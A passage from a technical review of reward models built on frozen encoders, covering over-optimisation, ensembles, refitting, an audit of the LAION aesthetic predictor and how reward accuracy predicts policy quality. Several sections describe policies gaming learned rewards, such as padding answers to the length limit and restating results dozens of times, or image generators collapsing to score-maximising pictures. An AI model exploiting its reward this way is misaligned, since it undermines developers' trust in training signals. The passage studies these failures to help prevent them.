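Before this training began, the critic's AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones was about 0.96. But among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones got lower scores. The researchers therefore tried subtracting a correction for length. They also tried replacing the corrected score with a threshold, so that an answer earned 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The policy started with an accuracy of 21.2% on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems:

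| Reward | Best accuracy (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, uncorrected | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| Partly corrected for length | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| More strongly corrected | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |
| Corrected, with a threshold (three runs) | 25.7 | 21.2 | Within 13% |
| Program's verdict on each answer | 25.0 | 21.7 | About flat |

Each of the best accuracies is the highest of many noisy tests, so it partly reflects luck. Even the run with the program's verdicts ended close to where it started, but the fall from 29.2% to 16.2% is much larger. By the end of the run where accuracy fell, 97% of answers were hitting the length limit, and the average answer stated its result 68 times, up from 1.8.

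The critic's ranking barely deteriorated. Its AUC did not fall in the partly corrected run and fell from 0.968 to 0.932 in the more strongly corrected run. This didn't protect the policy, partly because AUC pools answers to different problems, so recognising which problems are hard raises a critic's AUC. Among answers to the same problem, the AUC was only about 0.84. Like held-out accuracy, AUC can also miss small errors that the policy could exploit.

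The threshold stopped the decline because raising a score further above the cutoff brought no extra reward. The gains were small. At step 300, one of these runs averaged 41.1% across four test suites, compared with 40.0% at the start and 41.8% for training on the program's verdicts.

Some over-optimisation remained. At first, the share of answers that earned the reward exceeded the share that were correct by 0.5–1 percentage points. By step 300 the gap was 4.5–5.4 points, while the share of correct answers had risen by only 1 or 2 points, so most of the increase in reward was error. When Li and colleagues used the program's verdict for a random half of the answers, the final gap was only 1.3 points.

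The critic performed badly on unfamiliar outputs. When answers were truncated at 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% were finished, and only 21% of the answers above the cutoff were correct. Training in this setting lowered accuracy on full-length tests from 49.1% to 39.1%.

Parekh and Goyal also used a threshold, but only to withhold the normal reward for a correct answer when a probe on a frozen copy of the base model indicated that the policy had kept reasoning after the answer was settled. On programming problems, the share of answers with this padding fell from 27% to 8%. A GPT-4.1 judge that never saw the probe's scores also found less padding, rating 73% of answers free of it, up from 49%.

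However, the final policy solved 24 of 131 test problems, four fewer than a policy trained without the veto. This difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the improvement Parekh and Goyal highlight, from 30% to 37%, which compares the highest scores reached during each training run. They also report that the probe's AUC was 1.000 before, during and after training. The probe had scored 0.928 on ordinary held-out data, so the examples in this check may have been unusually easy.

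### Limiting how far the policy moves

Wolf and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that weaker penalties produced more useful tasks but less variety. At a strength of 0.02, the policy for maths problems collapsed completely. They settled on 0.1 for maths and 0.05 for coding.

Prasad and colleagues used a penalty of 0.02 without a collapse, but the two numbers are not comparable because a penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward. They also replaced the reference policy with the current policy at step 192. From then on, the penalty limited further movement but no longer measured the distance from the original Gemma. A developer who wants to know how far a policy has drifted should therefore record its divergence from the original model separately.

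### Several heads on one encoder

Another remedy is to train several heads and use their lowest score as the reward, so that an output must satisfy all of them. Wolf and colleagues tried this with two probes on the same frozen model:

| Solver | Reward | Useful puzzles (%) | Most common topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | One probe | 20.0 | 74 |
| 3 billion parameters | Lower of two | 17.3 | 69 |
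| 7 billion parameters | One probe | 12.6 | 67 |
| 7 billion parameters | Lower of two | 9.8 | 54 |

With the larger solver, the second probe made the puzzles more varied but reduced the gain in usefulness by more than a third. With the smaller solver, the change in variety was within the noise.

An ensemble can only remove errors that its members don't share. Suppose each head's error is the sum of a part s that all heads have in common and an independent part of its own. If k heads are averaged, the variance of the error is

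σ_s² + σ_e²/k

where σ_s² is the variance of the shared part and σ_e² that of each head's own part. If both are 0.5, one head has an error variance of 1 and five heads have 0.6, but no number of heads can bring it below 0.5. Optimisation can then favour outputs that all the heads overrate.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of fine-tuned reward models were more robust under optimisation when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more robust ensembles could still be exploited because their members shared some errors. Heads on one frozen encoder probably share even more. Using two different encoders would give more protection but require a second forward pass.

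### Refitting the head on new outputs

Refitting works only if the new labels contain information that the old head lacked. Wolf and colleagues collected valid puzzles that their probe had scored as useful but that turned out not to be when tested with the solver, and added puzzles from the overused topic. They trained a second probe to reject both kinds and used the lower of the two probes' scores as the reward. In one run, 15.3% of puzzles were useful, which kept about half of the original gain, and 32% were on the most common topic, the same share as before training.

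The second probe performed very badly as the only reward. The policy switched to very easy puzzles about manipulating text, only 1.8% of which were useful. Almost all the valid puzzles were again on a single topic. Training against known mistakes had created new ones, so a developer who refits a head needs to keep checking fresh outputs.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, refitted the head of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model without new labels. After each policy update, they took the answers that the model had scored highest and lowest and refitted the head as if people had preferred the highest-scoring ones. This raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, by 0.8–2.6 percentage points, but the win rate in summarising Reddit posts fell from 75% to 67%.

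Refitting a linear head on its own labels can reinforce its errors. The head labels the higher-scoring answer as better, and each gradient step widens the gap between the two scores. If the longer answer scores higher because the head overrates length, the update makes the head overrate length even more.

### Feeding the policy's states to the reward model

Huang and colleagues' main proposal, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's latest internal states as input, through a small attention layer. The layer's output gains weight in the score as training proceeds. The Skywork model's language network stays frozen. After each policy update, the researchers train only the attention layer and the head, again with labels from the reward model's own scores.

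R2M raised the length-adjusted win rates by 2.9–6.1 points and the summary win rate from 75% to about 81%. The reward model's accuracy at predicting held-out preferences also rose from 72.3% to 77–79%. The policy's states seem to matter, because replacing them with random noise lowered one length-adjusted win rate from 34.5% to 25.4%, below the 28.4% from the ordinary reward model. The new layer also has to be trained, because the summary win rate was only about 51% when Huang and colleagues left it untrained.

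A potential weakness of R2M is that a change in the policy's activations can change the score of the same text, which cannot happen with a frozen copy. The higher win rates suggest that this did little harm in these runs, but a longer run could turn out differently. R2M's policies also moved further from the reference policy than those trained with the ordinary reward, so some of the gain may come from stronger optimisation rather than a better reward.

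### Frozen and fine-tuned rewards at equal strength

None of these studies compares a head on frozen features with a fully fine-tuned reward model at the same KL divergence. Huang and colleagues come closest, having tried both refitting only the head during training and retraining the whole reward model beforehand on labelled preferences. The two methods' win rates differed by less than one percentage point on both chat and summaries, for every policy and training algorithm they used.

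That similarity is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because the two approaches used different labels, both started from a reward model whose encoder had already learned from preferences, and the policies may have moved different distances from their starting points. A proper comparison would fit a frozen-encoder head and a fine-tuned model to the same human choices, optimise a policy against each, and have people judge the outputs at several matched KL divergences.

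## The LAION aesthetic predictor as a worked case

The LAION aesthetic predictor, a widely used model for scoring images, is a small head on a frozen encoder. Researchers have traced who rated its training images, audited its scores on more than a billion pictures and trained image generators to raise those scores. Their work makes it possible to examine one model's fit to human choices, its performance with new raters and its behaviour under optimisation.

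Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher who founded the non-profit LAION, released the predictor in 2022. LAION used it to select attractive images from a huge collection of web images, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, on the selected images. The predictor therefore influenced image generators before anyone optimised against it directly.

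### What the predictor computes

The encoder belongs to the CLIP family, like the one PAL uses for images. The head turns CLIP's embedding of an image y into an estimate of how people would rate the image if asked how much they liked it, on a scale from 1 to 10:

score(y) = w · φ(y) + b

This formula doesn't include the prompt x because the predictor takes only the image as input, which was enough for its original purpose of sorting existing pictures.

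Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call the head a linear model, while Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, call it a feedforward neural network. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, describe a network of linear layers. The first two descriptions can both be right, because a stack of linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them computes a single weighted sum.

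The reported amounts of training data differ too. Black and colleagues give 176,000 ratings, whereas Taylor and colleagues count 428,632 images in three datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of a photography competition site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

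The smaller figure probably covers only Simulacra, because 146,372 images with 1.2 ratings each make about 176,000 ratings. It can't be the total for all three datasets, since AVA alone has about 54 million. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues, 2026) used another version of the predictor, a linear one trained on AVA and LAION-Logos, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

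### Whose taste the ratings record

AVA's ratings come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site where members voted on each other's photographs between 2002 and 2012. They judged each photograph against the theme of a contest, so votes are comparable only within a theme. Contests with negative themes, such as fear, tended to produce lower scores. The predictor treats all these votes as if they were on one scale, so it could learn to score frightening pictures lower even though voters never compared them with cheerful ones. Pooling ratings from generous and strict raters causes the same problem.

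Of the 294 volunteers who rated the AI-generated images in Simulacra, the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings, so differences between raters average out less than the number of volunteers suggests. If rater i supplies a share sᵢ of the ratings, these differences add a variance of B × Σ sᵢ² to the average rating, where B is the variance between raters. With equal shares, the sum would be 1/294. Here it is at least 50 × (0.874/50)² ≈ 0.015, or about 1/65. The differences therefore average out no better than they would with about 65 equally active raters.

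Simulacra's documentation warns that the volunteers were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, and says that most presumably lived in the United States and Europe. LAION collected LAION-Logos to help the predictor judge images containing text, and explains the dataset in a single sentence. In both datasets, at least half of the images have only one rating.

Schuhmann included each dataset once, so an image with one rating counts as much as an image with 200. If ratings of the same picture typically vary by 1.5 points, a single rating differs from the picture's true average by about 1.5 points, while the mean of 210 ratings differs from it by about 0.1.

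Schuhmann chose this weighting according to his "subjective taste", and the design of the head by visual inspection. These checks can show that the scores suited him, but not how closely they match other people's ratings. There is therefore little evidence for ordinary fit, even though it is usually the easiest thing to test.

### Patterns in more than a billion scores

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on three collections, mainly by comparing images above and below a score of 6.5, a threshold researchers often use to select high-quality images.

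The largest collection was the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, about 1.2 billion web images that had already scored at least 4.5. Only about one in 1,900 reached 6.5. Captions in this top group mentioned women, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians more often than chance would predict, and men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews and Muslims less often. "Woman" or "women" occurred in 15,706 captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none.

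Captions can't show why this happens. A studio portrait and a blurred snapshot may both have the caption "woman", so the predictor may be responding to the kind of photograph rather than its subject. Captions also leave out a lot. For example, Taylor and colleagues point out that people rarely mention that someone is white.

The second collection was 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 of them reached 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The results for some of the museum's departments were:

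| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

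Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor's scores reflect western tastes. They also suggest that it scores flat, figurative pictures higher than physical objects. The table supports this second explanation more strongly. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of any department.

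The third collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 images, mostly by western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high. Édouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, had 208 of 214 pictures above the threshold, while Picasso had one of 762.

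Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor is closer to a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. That explanation may be too narrow, because Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score (5.89) than Realist ones (5.87). A preference for recognisable scenes would fit the results better.

The audit shows that the scores follow systematic patterns, but not whether they agree with new raters' choices, because Taylor and colleagues did not collect any. Many people might also prefer a Cortès street scene to a Picasso. Researchers could test this by asking people in several countries to compare pairs of these images, then counting how often the predictor agrees with each group.

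### Faces with lighter or darker skin

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) made the skin in 210 photographs of real faces lighter or darker in small steps, because comparing different pictures can't isolate the effect of one attribute. Four models scored the resulting 1,470 images: the LAION predictor, PickScore and two other models trained on human preferences, HPSv2 and ImageReward.

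The LAION predictor scored the unedited faces at or near the top, and edits in either direction lowered the scores. Changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered them by a similar amount. Xu concludes that the predictor mainly rewards fidelity, meaning closeness to the original pixels, rather than a particular skin tone. A small but statistically significant tilt towards lighter skin remained. On real faces, PickScore also showed the fidelity pattern, but HPSv2 and ImageReward did not.

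On 54 computer-generated faces, darker skin raised the LAION predictor's score. Selecting the best of four versions shifted skin tone by about one level on a six-level scale, compared with almost no shift on real faces. Xu treats the result for generated faces as misleading. But a reward model used to train an image generator scores generated faces, so this result may be more relevant for that use.

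Heavy editing can make a photograph look unnatural, so human raters might also prefer the originals. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the predictor's scores differ from people's judgements. It also doesn't refute the patterns in captions and art, which Xu says it was not designed to test.

### Training generators to raise the score

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Black et al. and Clark et al. both trained version 1.4 to produce images with higher predictor scores, using 50 steps per image and the names of 45 common animals as prompts.

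Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each step as an action. The generator draws each step from a normal distribution, so the step's probability is easy to compute. Training then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable, by following the gradient

E[score(y₀) × Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ₋₁ | yₜ, x)]

Here yₜ is the image with t steps left, y₀ is the finished image, and the gradient is with respect to the generator's weights. DDPO needs only the score, so it works with any reward.

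The generator moved from naturalistic pictures of animals to artistic drawings. One possible reason is that the images with the highest human ratings were mostly artworks, according to Black and colleagues. The shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that the predictor measures photorealism. It also shows that a reward's preferences among existing images may not reveal what optimisation will produce.

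Black and colleagues showed images from the last checkpoint before visible deterioration, so their pictures do not show how the process ends. A bug affected their original aesthetic results. In corrected runs they gave to Clark and colleagues, the average score reached 7.4 after 50,000 images. Only two of the museum's images scored 7 or more. If both studies used the same version of the predictor, the average animal drawing scored higher than almost every museum image, which suggests that the generator was producing images well outside the range of ordinary pictures.

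Direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT), developed by Clark and colleagues, also uses the reward model's gradient. It computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the score, then carries this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Carrying the gradient through only the last denoising step worked better than carrying it through all 50, apparently because gradients grew too large over long chains.

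The images improved at first, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Randomly disabling 95% of the units in the predictor during training did not prevent this. Adding a reward for differences between images restored some variety, but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylised.

Clark and colleagues found that shrinking the changes to the generator's weights after training limited over-optimisation better than a KL penalty or stopping early. They tested this by training on HPSv2 and checking with PickScore, so it may not work as well for the aesthetic predictor.

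### A score that ignores the prompt

The predictor does not take the prompt as input, so the same image scores highest for every prompt. With no KL penalty, a perfectly optimised policy would produce that image for both "mouse" and "camel". With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy weights each image's reference probability by exp(score/β), so the prompt affects the output only through the reference policy.

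Suppose that, when asked for a mouse, the original generator draws a mouse 99% of the time and a mountain lake 1% of the time. The mouse scores 5.5 and the lake scores 6.5. With β = 1, the ideal policy draws the lake 2.7% of the time. It draws the lake 60% of the time with β = 0.2 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1.

Penalising uncertain scores would not solve this problem. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combine such a penalty with a KL penalty. They argue that the KL penalty keeps outputs valid, such as natural-looking images, while the uncertainty penalty keeps them close to the reward model's training data. A picture of a mountain lake looks natural and resembles many pictures that people have rated highly, so the uncertainty penalty would do little to discourage it. Only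 the KL penalty would favour the mouse, because the original generator rarely draws a lake when asked for a mouse.

A more direct remedy is a reward that depends on the prompt. Clark and colleagues trained a generator on a mixture of the aesthetic score and two rewards that compare the image with the prompt, PickScore and HPSv2. The trained generator almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when asked for one, while the original did so less than half the time.

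### Tilting images along the score

Karczewski and colleagues showed how to raise the score without training a generator specifically for it. They aim for the same ideal policy as above, but build it from noisy embeddings. Their diffusion model generates an image together with its CLIP embedding φ, scaled to length 1. During training, they add noise to the embedding:

z = τφ + √τ ε

where ε is standard normal noise and τ sets how much of the embedding survives. The probability of observing z = a, for an image with embedding φ, is proportional to

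exp(−‖a − τφ‖² / 2τ) ∝ exp(a · φ − τ‖φ‖² / 2)

The final term is the same for every image because every φ has length 1. By Bayes' rule, generating an image as if its noisy embedding were a multiplies the image's original probability by exp(a · φ). If a points along the predictor's weights, the resulting distribution is exactly the ideal policy for the aesthetic score. The developer only needs to shift one of the generator's inputs, and each image takes no more computation than usual. This works because the head is linear and the encoder is fixed.

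Karczewski and colleagues tested it on 1,536 images from 24 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also scored the results with MUSIQ and NIMA, two aesthetic predictors that don't use CLIP. They measured realism as the share of images that resemble a real photograph of the same class, according to a separate encoder. Held-out real photographs score 0.87 on this measure.

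| Method | LAION score | MUSIQ | NIMA | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 4.71 | 4.18 | 4.38 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-16 | 5.41 | 4.63 | 4.93 | 0.60 |
| Moderate tilt | 5.37 | 4.73 | 5.09 | 0.59 |
| Strong tilt | 5.81 | 5.09 | 5.64 | 0.51 |
| Gradient guidance | 5.83 | 4.41 | 4.81 | 0.51 |

The moderate tilt roughly matches best-of-16 in one-sixteenth of the computing time. The strong tilt raises all three aesthetic scores further, but fewer of the images look real, so a developer who checked only the aesthetic scores would miss the decline.

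At high strengths, the cosine similarity between an image's actual embedding and the one generated with it also fell, from 0.82 to 0.72. The tilt acts on the generated embedding, so some of the apparent gain did not carry over to the image.

MUSIQ and NIMA do not use CLIP, so their agreement with the LAION predictor suggests that the tilt does more than exploit quirks of that encoder. But both learned from AVA's ratings, as did this version of the predictor, so the agreement does not show that people other than the voters on dpchallenge.com would like the images.

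### Separating the causes

Optimising against the predictor can produce images that ignore the prompt because the predictor takes only the image as input. New raters or a fine-tuned encoder would not fix this if the image were still the only input. Giving a linear head the prompt's embedding as a separate input would not change how it ranks images for the same prompt. The score has to depend on how the image and the prompt relate, for example through the similarity of their embeddings.

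The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, which also explains why the generator could collapse to similar pictures across different prompts, but not why it loses variety in general. Clark and colleagues found that generators overfitted to HPSv2 or PickScore also became less diverse and less photorealistic, although both rewards take the prompt as input and have fine-tuned encoders. As with the coding puzzles, scoring outputs one at a time does not reward variety among them.

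The preference for recognisable scenes probably comes from the raters and from what they rated, since about 60% of the training images were competition photographs. The audits don't rule out the encoder as a cause, however, because CLIP may represent abstract paintings or bronze vessels poorly. Fitting a new head to new raters' judgements of the museum images would help to distinguish these explanations.

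Gradient guidance gives the clearest sign of a weakness in the encoder. It follows the score's gradient back through CLIP to the image while the image is forming. It reached the same LAION score as the strong tilt but raised MUSIQ by only 0.23 points, compared with 0.91 for the tilt. Both methods used the same head and the same ratings, so neither of those alone can explain the difference. Gradient guidance seems to have changed the images in ways that move CLIP's embedding in the rewarded direction but barely raise the scores from other predictors.

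## Optimised outputs judged by new raters

When a developer releases an optimised policy, its outputs are usually of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data, and most of the people who read them contributed none of that data. A reward model could pass separate tests on optimised outputs and on new raters but still fail when new raters judge optimised outputs, because optimisation can turn a modest difference in taste between the original and new raters into a large one.

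### How a difference in taste grows

As a simplified illustration of the effect, suppose the reference policy's embeddings follow a standard normal distribution, so each coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model has weights w, and a new rater has weights v at an angle θ to w.

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(w · φ/β). With normal embeddings, this only moves the mean:

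exp(−‖φ‖²/2) × exp(w · φ/β) ∝ exp(−‖φ − w/β‖²/2)

The new mean is w/β, and the KL divergence is half its squared length. A policy that spends its whole KL budget K therefore moves the mean a distance of √(2K) in the direction of w. The new rater's average reward changes by

gain = |v| cos θ √(2K)

A held-out test on random pairs from the reference policy measures how often w and v rank two outputs in the same order. That probability is 1 − θ/π, which doesn't depend on K.

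The table gives the gains in multiples of |v|. The last column is the chance that the new rater prefers a random optimised output to a random reference output, if the rater's choices are noise-free. It equals Φ(√K cos θ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| cos θ | Agreement on reference pairs | Gain at K = 0.5 | Gain at K = 8 | Optimised output preferred at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
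| 1 | 100% | 1 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.5 | 2 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.25 | 1 | 76% |
| −0.25 | 42% | −0.25 | −1 | 24% |

A rater with 42% agreement in a held-out test is only slightly below chance, but at K = 8 prefers the original policy's output about three times out of four. Averaging over raters can hide this. If 80% of new raters have a cosine of 0.5 and 20% have a cosine of −0.25, average agreement is 62% and the average gain at K = 8 is 1.4|v|, even though one rater in five is worse off.

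The square root also applies beyond this example. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that the gain in reward can't exceed a multiple of √K if the reference policy's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For normally distributed rewards, the best policy reaches that limit exactly, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026).

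### Where the illustration fails

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If they are normally distributed, the formulas still hold with the correlation between the two sets of scores in place of cos θ, and the standard deviation of the rater's scores in place of |v|. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted separate rewards to two halves of their raters, the weights had a cosine of only 0.37 but the scores had a correlation of 0.92. The ideal policy for one half's reward would therefore give the other half 92% of the gain it would get from its own. A policy trained by reinforcement learning might do worse, because it can drift in directions where reference outputs hardly vary and the two sets of weights disagree.

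The illustration also assumes that the policy can move any distance in any direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses the case where the policy reaches a limit on what is possible and can raise the proxy only by moving along that limit. The true reward can then fall even if θ is less than 90 degrees. Suppose, in two dimensions, that θ is 60 degrees and the line perpendicular to the limit lies halfway between w and v. For each unit the policy moves along the limit, the proxy rises by 0.5|w| and the rater's reward falls by 0.5|v|. This rater agrees with the reward model on 67% of reference pairs, but their reward would rise only until the policy reached the limit and would then fall.

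Measured accuracy doesn't directly give the angle, because real choices are noisy. An accuracy of 67% could come from a difference in taste, noise or both, and only a difference in taste makes optimisation less useful to the rater. The formulas also leave out anything a new rater values that the embedding doesn't record.

### Accurate rewards can teach slowly

Even with the same raters, held-out accuracy may poorly predict how good an optimised policy will be. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning also needs the reward to vary enough among the policy's current outputs.

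A policy might write two answers equally often and have one adjustable number, a logit, for each. The gradient for an answer's logit is the answer's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer's gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, it is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Both pairs of rewards rank the answers correctly, but the second produces a gradient 100 times smaller.

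Multiplying the second reward by 100 would remove this difference, so Razin and colleagues put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them. A reward can still have low variance under a policy if its values differ mainly on outputs that the policy rarely writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. For the simplest kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

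They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy against several reward models, with another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. One reward model had perfect accuracy but low variance, because the researchers had squeezed ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on proxies that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs.

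The negative correlation is partly an artefact of including a reward designed to be accurate but slow. Averaging variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94, higher than either gave alone. In longer runs, the gold reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell. More accurate rewards typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

This theory is mainly about speed. In the illustration, the variance of the reward is |w|², but the new rater's gain at a given K depends only on the direction of w. Higher variance therefore gets the policy to the same point sooner, which doesn't help a rater with a negative cosine. Razin and colleagues found something similar among publicly available reward models. The one with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but this didn't lead to a higher gold reward because the model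 was inaccurate.

### The most accurate judge was not the best teacher

Reward variance can't explain every gap between accuracy and policy quality. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied reward models that compare two stories and output which one is better, without scoring either. Some models generated reasoning before the answer, while others gave only the answer. The reasoning models were more accurate on held-out pairs at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

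The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO, which repeatedly samples two stories from the current policy and uses the judge to pick the better one. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only judge produced the better policy, according to a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. With each policy measured at its best, the average lead was 126 Elo points, or a win rate of about 67%. Further training could also make a judge more accurate but less useful for training policies. One reasoning judge produced a better policy from a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy than from a later one with 82.3%.

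These results depend heavily on the gold judge. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched 79% of held-out votes, but nobody checked it against people's opinions of the optimised stories. It was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as the smaller judges, so it may share their biases. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared some of the best outputs, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy began with the same line, which human readers might penalise more than the gold judge did.

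### Accuracy and fresh human votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran a similar comparison with people as the final judges. They used nine reward models to label the same sets of responses, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

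Accuracy on earlier Chatbot Arena votes was the best predictor of how well the trained policies performed, with a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, were negatively correlated with the policies' performance. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues had compared many predictors. The policies also performed similarly. The best would beat the original Llama model in about 55% of comparisons, and four of the nine scored slightly below it.

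The conflict with Razin and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because Frick and colleagues used each reward model only to rank 16 responses to a prompt and pick a preferred and a rejected one. Squeezing the scores together would not change those choices, so reward variance could not matter. They also generated all the responses before training began, which gave the policy less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the judges kept receiving new outputs as the policy changed.

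Accuracy may be more useful for ruling out bad reward models than for choosing among good ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores roughly indicated policy quality for weak reward models, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, where reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

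There is even less evidence for personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* ranked six reward models by their accuracy on preference pairs from PRISM and compared this ranking with how well the models guided a small policy. The rank correlation was 0.09 for best-of-16 and 0.14 for reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the benchmark's own pairs correlated more strongly, at 0.26 and 0.37, but with six models a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. A language model, rather than the users themselves, judged the outputs using each user's criteria.

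### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Outputs | Judges | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of comparisons | Ordinary | Familiar raters | Fit to the training raters |
| Split by rater | Ordinary | New raters | Whether the fit extends to other people |
| Gold model | Optimised | A model standing in for people | Over-optimisation that this model can detect |
| Simulated users | Optimised | A language model playing each rater | A rough ranking of policies |
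| Returning raters | Optimised | People who supplied training data | Whether the training raters like the result |
| Fresh ratings | Optimised | New raters | The effect of both changes together |

A stored dataset can supply only the first two tests, because its raters made their choices before the optimised outputs existed. Bose and colleagues point out that researchers can't go back and ask those raters about new responses. Researchers usually ask language models instead. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, has language models rate the outputs of policies trained on a personalised reward.

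In principle, researchers could estimate a new rater's opinion of the optimised policy from old ratings, by giving more weight to outputs that the policy has made more probable. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that an accurate estimate needs about exp(K) samples, where K is the optimised policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in nats. That is about 3,000 rated outputs at K = 8 and about 485 million at K = 20. PRISM has an average of about 46 ratings per participant, which is enough for a divergence of about 3.8 nats. This calculation also assumes that the rated answers came from the reference policy, but PRISM's came from 21 language models.

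Another shortcut is to fit a head to the new rater's earlier choices and use it to score the optimised outputs. But if the head uses the same frozen embedding as the reward model, it would also miss differences between outputs that the embedding doesn't capture.

### Asking the original raters again

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants from 52 countries two years after they had contributed to the PRISM dataset. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices. The third added a personal code for each participant, built from a small set of shared components, much like a reward basis. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

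Each participant wrote their own opening prompts and chose the best of the four replies:

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the ordinary model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with personal codes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Optimisation therefore helped, but most of the benefit came from pooled preferences. Personal codes added only 1.5 rating points, consistent with the small gains from personal rewards in tests on stored choices.

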